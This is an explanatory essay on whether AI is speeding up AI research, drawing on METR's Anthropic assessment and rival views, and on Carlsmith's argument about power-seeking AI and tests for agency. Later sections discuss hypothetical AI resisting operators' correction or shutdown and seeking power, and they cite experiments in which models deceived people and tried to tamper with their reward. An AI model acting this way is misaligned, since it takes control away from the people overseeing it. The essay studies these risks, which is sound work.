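"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher had therefore fallen by about 7 per cent a year.

A better instrument raises progress per researcher. If a simulator doubled it in chip design, the field would at first progress twice as fast. But if the number of researchers stayed the same and progress per researcher kept declining at the same rate, the extra speed would be gone after about ten years. Another instrument could then restore it, as has happened through much of the history of science.

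A system that can do research on its own adds to the number of researchers. A company with 1,000 human researchers could run copies of it that do the work of another 9,000, without waiting for more people to be trained. If the systems do AI research, they can also improve their successors.

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company, and doubling their ability doubles how much research they do each month. Each doubling also takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas are found first. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the one after that 6.75. But if each takes three times as much research as the last, the times are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. The AI Futures Project compares these two effects, the growth in research output and the growing difficulty of each doubling. Its simulations range from superintelligence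 within months of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an acceleration that fades until more computing power is available.

Instruments can be part of a similar loop. Engineers use computers to design faster chips, which make better design tools possible. But people still do much of the work, so the number of people limits how fast the loop can run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

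- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).
- METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

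Lifland and colleagues calculate from these estimates that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Few people had found their August model surprisingly cautious, yet even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to produce this result. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

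1. The ability of a model depends on its training computation and on the quality of the algorithms. If both had been contributing equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If progress is proportional to √(labour × experiments) and the experiments stay the same, labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or 4 to 9 times.
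3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure further, to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The match is striking, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and different assumptions in the second step would give a very different answer.

In the ideas equation, most of this gain still looks like more progress per researcher. METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". Cotra compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Language models can do many kinds of task, but people at Anthropic still use them somewhat like an instrument.

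Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. The remaining figures depend on some debatable choices. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks.

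Faster progress may also come from a change in the models. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method can speed up progress even if people do all the research, so we can't tell from a rising benchmark curve alone whether people or AI did the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results for public models alone could fit a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. He thinks the unreleased models, which METR was able to include, rule this out.

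The definition of acceleration matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

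The policy covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the policy had covered only observed progress, the company could have kept arguing about whether 1.97 fell short of the threshold of 2.

### Google DeepMind's steadier curve

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment.

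In an interview published on 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International, which reported the remark, uses the phrase to mean AI helping to build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than research done without people.

The October report is better evidence about the pace because it rests on measurements, while the other statement was a remark in an interview. But both statements could be true. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs ever more research effort to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying much of the extra effort while the curve stays straight. The difference from Anthropic could also be real, since the companies may use AI differently and they measure progress with different indexes.

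### The argument that experiments and adoption set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any kind of AI will speed up science and the economy as much as these forecasts suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly while the other two stages take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

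*Could AI slow science?*, an essay from the same year, extends the argument to research. The number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century, but by most measures progress has not sped up to match. If the bottleneck is in checking, understanding and building on results, a machine that produces more results could make it worse. The first model applies here too, with the remaining 70 per cent of the project depending on reviewers, regulators and patients in clinical trials.

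Software offers some support. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Biology also offers some, since accurate protein predictions have so far added little to the total output of experimental structures. Mathematics is the main counterexample, because it needs no laboratory and proof assistants have automated much of the checking.

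METR's finding hardly tests the argument about adoption, because an AI company can adopt its own tools within days and runs its experiments on computers. The finding is also about benchmarks with clear answers, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with what happens afterwards in hospitals, offices and factories. They could accept that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast and still expect slow change elsewhere.

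The argument about experiments conflicts more directly with Cotra's, because her formula, √(labour × experiments), lets extra labour partly make up for scarce experiments. With the same experiments and 100 times as much labour, the result is ten times as large. But if every discovery needs a fixed number of experiments, extra labour adds nothing once the laboratory is fully booked. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis.

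Outside AI research, how much better researchers could speed up science probably varies by field. A cell culture that needs two weeks to grow will need two weeks whoever designed the experiment. But a very good researcher, human or not, might learn as much from three cultures as others do from ten, so even a fully booked laboratory could produce results about three times as fast. Clinical trials leave less room for this, because a drug's long-term side effects take years to appear however well designed the trial is.

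## Risk assessments built on planning and agency

Some risk assessors ask whether an AI system pursues goals, as well as what it can do, because a system that pursues goals might work against the people trying to correct it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith based a long assessment for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), on this question. It estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070.

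### Three properties in place of "AI"

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the word "AI" to pick out the dangerous systems. The argument covers only systems with three properties:

- A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
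- It has strategic awareness if that model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out what would happen if someone tried to turn it off about as well as a person could.

A system can have one property without the others. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the board. A thermostat doesn't plan, and a language model that writes a business plan on request isn't necessarily planning in Carlsmith's sense, which requires a system to choose its outputs because they promote its objectives.

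A weather model forecasts better than any unaided person and contains a detailed model of the atmosphere, but it doesn't use that model to choose actions, and the model doesn't include people. A regression that scores borrowers has none of the three properties. Carlsmith's test therefore classifies some programs in the opposite way to the European guidelines, which exclude a minimax chess program, which plans its moves, and include a learned weather model, which doesn't plan.

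### From planning to catastrophe

Six premises lead from these properties to an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | For a weather model or a regression |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | Fails, because neither plans or has strategic awareness |
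| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Fails, because people want these tools for their predictions |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | Fails, because neither seeks power |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Fails, because any damage would come from errors |
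| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Fails, because neither would resist being switched off |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Holds, whatever the cause |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He also found that pessimistic and optimistic probabilities gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. The premises about incentives now look more likely to be true than they did in 2021, since leading AI companies are competing to build agents. A reader who considers the first two premises certain would get about 10 per cent by multiplying the other four.

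The third and fourth premises depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with almost any objective, so a planning system with a faulty objective will tend to seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. Operators can correct this. But if the system planned strategically, it might break into other computers to improve its calculations, or stop the operators from taking back the grid, because both would help it supply its favoured town.

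OpenAI observed something similar on a small scale when it trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith admits it is unclear how much planning this involved.

### Would planners seek that much power?

Thorstad, another philosopher, objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Carlsmith replies to a similar objection that people hold back partly because they have limited abilities and face laws and rivals. Most people wouldn't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar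 company, but they would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training will give AI systems restraints that still work when power is easy to get.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support instrumental convergence with a theorem. In a simplified version, an agent can reach one outcome by switching off and nine by staying on. If the agent's values for the ten outcomes are random, the outcome it values most will require staying on nine times out of ten.

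Thorstad replaces the "off" outcome with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 90 states and the rest of the world had nine, the same reasoning would predict that about 91 per cent of agents go there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what agents do. The second is more plausible, because developers don't assign values at random.

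This is a strong objection to the theorem, but Carlsmith also relies on the less formal point that training can produce goals nobody intended. For example, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, and in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that such failures come from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But its answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task, when nobody has asked it the moral question.

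### When people supply the planning

A catastrophe can happen even if no single machine has all three properties. A person can supply the planning and awareness while a program supplies the capability.

In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips turns all available matter into them, including people. In a modified version, the system is extraordinarily good at production but does not plan strategically, and its owner wants power. The owner breaks a plan into steps that the system can carry out, makes the strategic decisions, hides the operation and expands it as it succeeds. Everyone else could end up dead or permanently powerless, as in the original.

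Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States reportedly developed with Israel, is a real case of this division of labour. It damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but people had gathered the intelligence, chosen the target and planned the attack over several years. A program can therefore be an effective weapon without any strategy of its own. Stuxnet is poor evidence about catastrophe, because the damage was limited and Iran continued to enrich uranium. Nuclear weapons are better evidence, since they could cause a catastrophe and neither the bombs nor the simulations used to maintain them plan anything.

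One could object that the owner and the program together have all three properties, so Carlsmith's test still identifies the danger. Carlsmith allows several narrow systems to qualify jointly. In one of his examples, one program proposes business plans, a second predicts earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. People could do some of this work, but he notes that replacing a machine with a person may make no difference if the person doesn't constrain what the whole system does.

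Even so, human involvement affects how others can respond. Police can arrest the owner, and governments can restrict access to the program. Conspirators leave messages and payments that investigators can follow, while plans inside a neural network may be unreadable. One person can also direct only a limited number of systems at once. Carlsmith counts companies and nations as human agents, and his estimate leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

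The modified example therefore refutes the claim that an AI catastrophe requires a system with all three properties, but not Carlsmith's argument, which he describes as only one version of the worry. The example also needs a further step to show that the loss of power would be permanent, because an owner who depends on human helpers can lose their support, and any owner will eventually die.

A further but less convincing argument is that this danger could arrive first, because capability may develop well before planning. Planning can, however, be easy to add to a capable system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that someone could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results. An owner who approves every step would also be slower than a rival who doesn't, and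 Carlsmith expects such competitive pressure to favour fuller automation. The machine could therefore end up doing most of the planning, even if a human did it at first.

### A formal test for agents

All of these arguments assume that an assessor can recognise an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on cause and effect. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

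Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. That change in behaviour is the evidence of agency.

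The same method can distinguish an agent's goals from its means of reaching them. The experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and the mouse learns to choose the opposite direction. Then the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. It would still respond to changes in how its choices affected the supply of cheese.

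A thermostat fails the test because it would still turn the heater on in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

A finished weather model also fails this test. If publishing a forecast of rain caused rain, a simulation would still solve the same equations, and a trained network would still use the same weights. The process that trained the network is harder to classify. It would produce a different network if developers scored forecasts differently, so it arguably pursues a good score. However, forecasts can't change the past weather in the training data, so training gives the network no practice at influencing the weather.

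Suppose a language-model agent controls the heater. If someone tells it that the heater now cools, it will probably leave the heater off in a cold room, and so pass the test. Kenton and colleagues think most programs trained by reinforcement learning fail once training ends, because their behaviour is then fixed. A language model's weights are usually fixed after training too, but its behaviour can still change in response to what it is told.

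### What the test leaves undecided

One could reply that the message about the heater is a new input to an unchanged rule. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, discuss this difficulty in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They note that a fixed rule looks adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a different output for the same input. They argue that other parts of agency also depend on such choices. A person holding a stick can count as a single system that includes the stick, or as a person using a tool. Even a rock could have the "goal" of rolling downhill, unless an observer has some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

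Kenton and colleagues accept that their result depends on which variables an experimenter includes. Their method also wrongly assigns all the decisions of a person and a robot to a single agent when the two share the same goal, so it would have trouble separating the owner from the program in the modified paperclip example.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is no longer an objective feature of a system. This objection matters more for a theory of agency than for a risk assessment. An assessor worried about loss of control has a practical reason to include everything that can act without a person's approval.

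A bigger limitation for an assessor is that a system can pass the test without being dangerous, as the mouse does. The test doesn't measure capability, and a system could adapt to changes without knowing anything about power over people. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's definition but also requires a system to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, which is closer to Carlsmith's idea of planning.

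### Planning and awareness in current models

Recent evaluations have begun to measure these properties separately from skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that require information gathering, mental effort and plan execution. It uses small subtasks to estimate how well each model could do on a larger task. If a model could complete an estimated 80 per cent of the larger task but completes only 60 per cent, the shortfall suggests that it isn't using all its ability towards the goal. The models' goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their overall performance. Motivational prompts changed their goal-directedness only moderately.

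*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to Kenton's test because the researchers changed the agent's surroundings. The agent coped well with changes that did not alter a task's difficulty, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. Harder tasks affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The researchers also examined the model's internal representations, since a system with harmful goals might behave well during a test if that helped it.

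Both evaluations are better evidence about planning than about strategic awareness. On awareness, Bengio and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models deceived people when doing so helped achieve a goal, and one model tried unsuccessfully to tamper with its own reward. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use. The models tested were also much older than those available now.

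### Loss of control, misuse and error

The risk that people lose control of a system depends on agency, because the system has to act against their efforts to correct it. The risks of misuse and error do not depend on agency. A user who misuses a system can supply the goal and the plan, and Robodebt produced incorrect welfare debts by averaging people's income.

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could also check the actions that an agent proposes and block those with too high a risk of harm. If the design worked, it would greatly reduce the risk of losing control. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still misuse it, for example by asking how to build a weapon, so it would need technical safeguards, security and legal rules.

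Classifying a system as "AI" is therefore a poor substitute for assessing each risk. To judge the risk of losing control of a system, an assessor needs to know whether it plans, what information it has about people's power over it and what actions it can take. The risk of misuse depends mainly on what the system can do and who has access to it, and the risk of error on how many people rely on its output and whether anyone checks it. A learned weather model raises little concern about control but could do serious harm if it failed to predict a storm.

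Agency also comes in degrees and can change after release. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting it by narrowing a system's knowledge, shortening how far ahead it can plan or restricting its actions. A customer could undo the limit on actions by connecting the model to email, a bank account and a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. An assessment of the model alone would then be out of date, even though the model itself had not changed.
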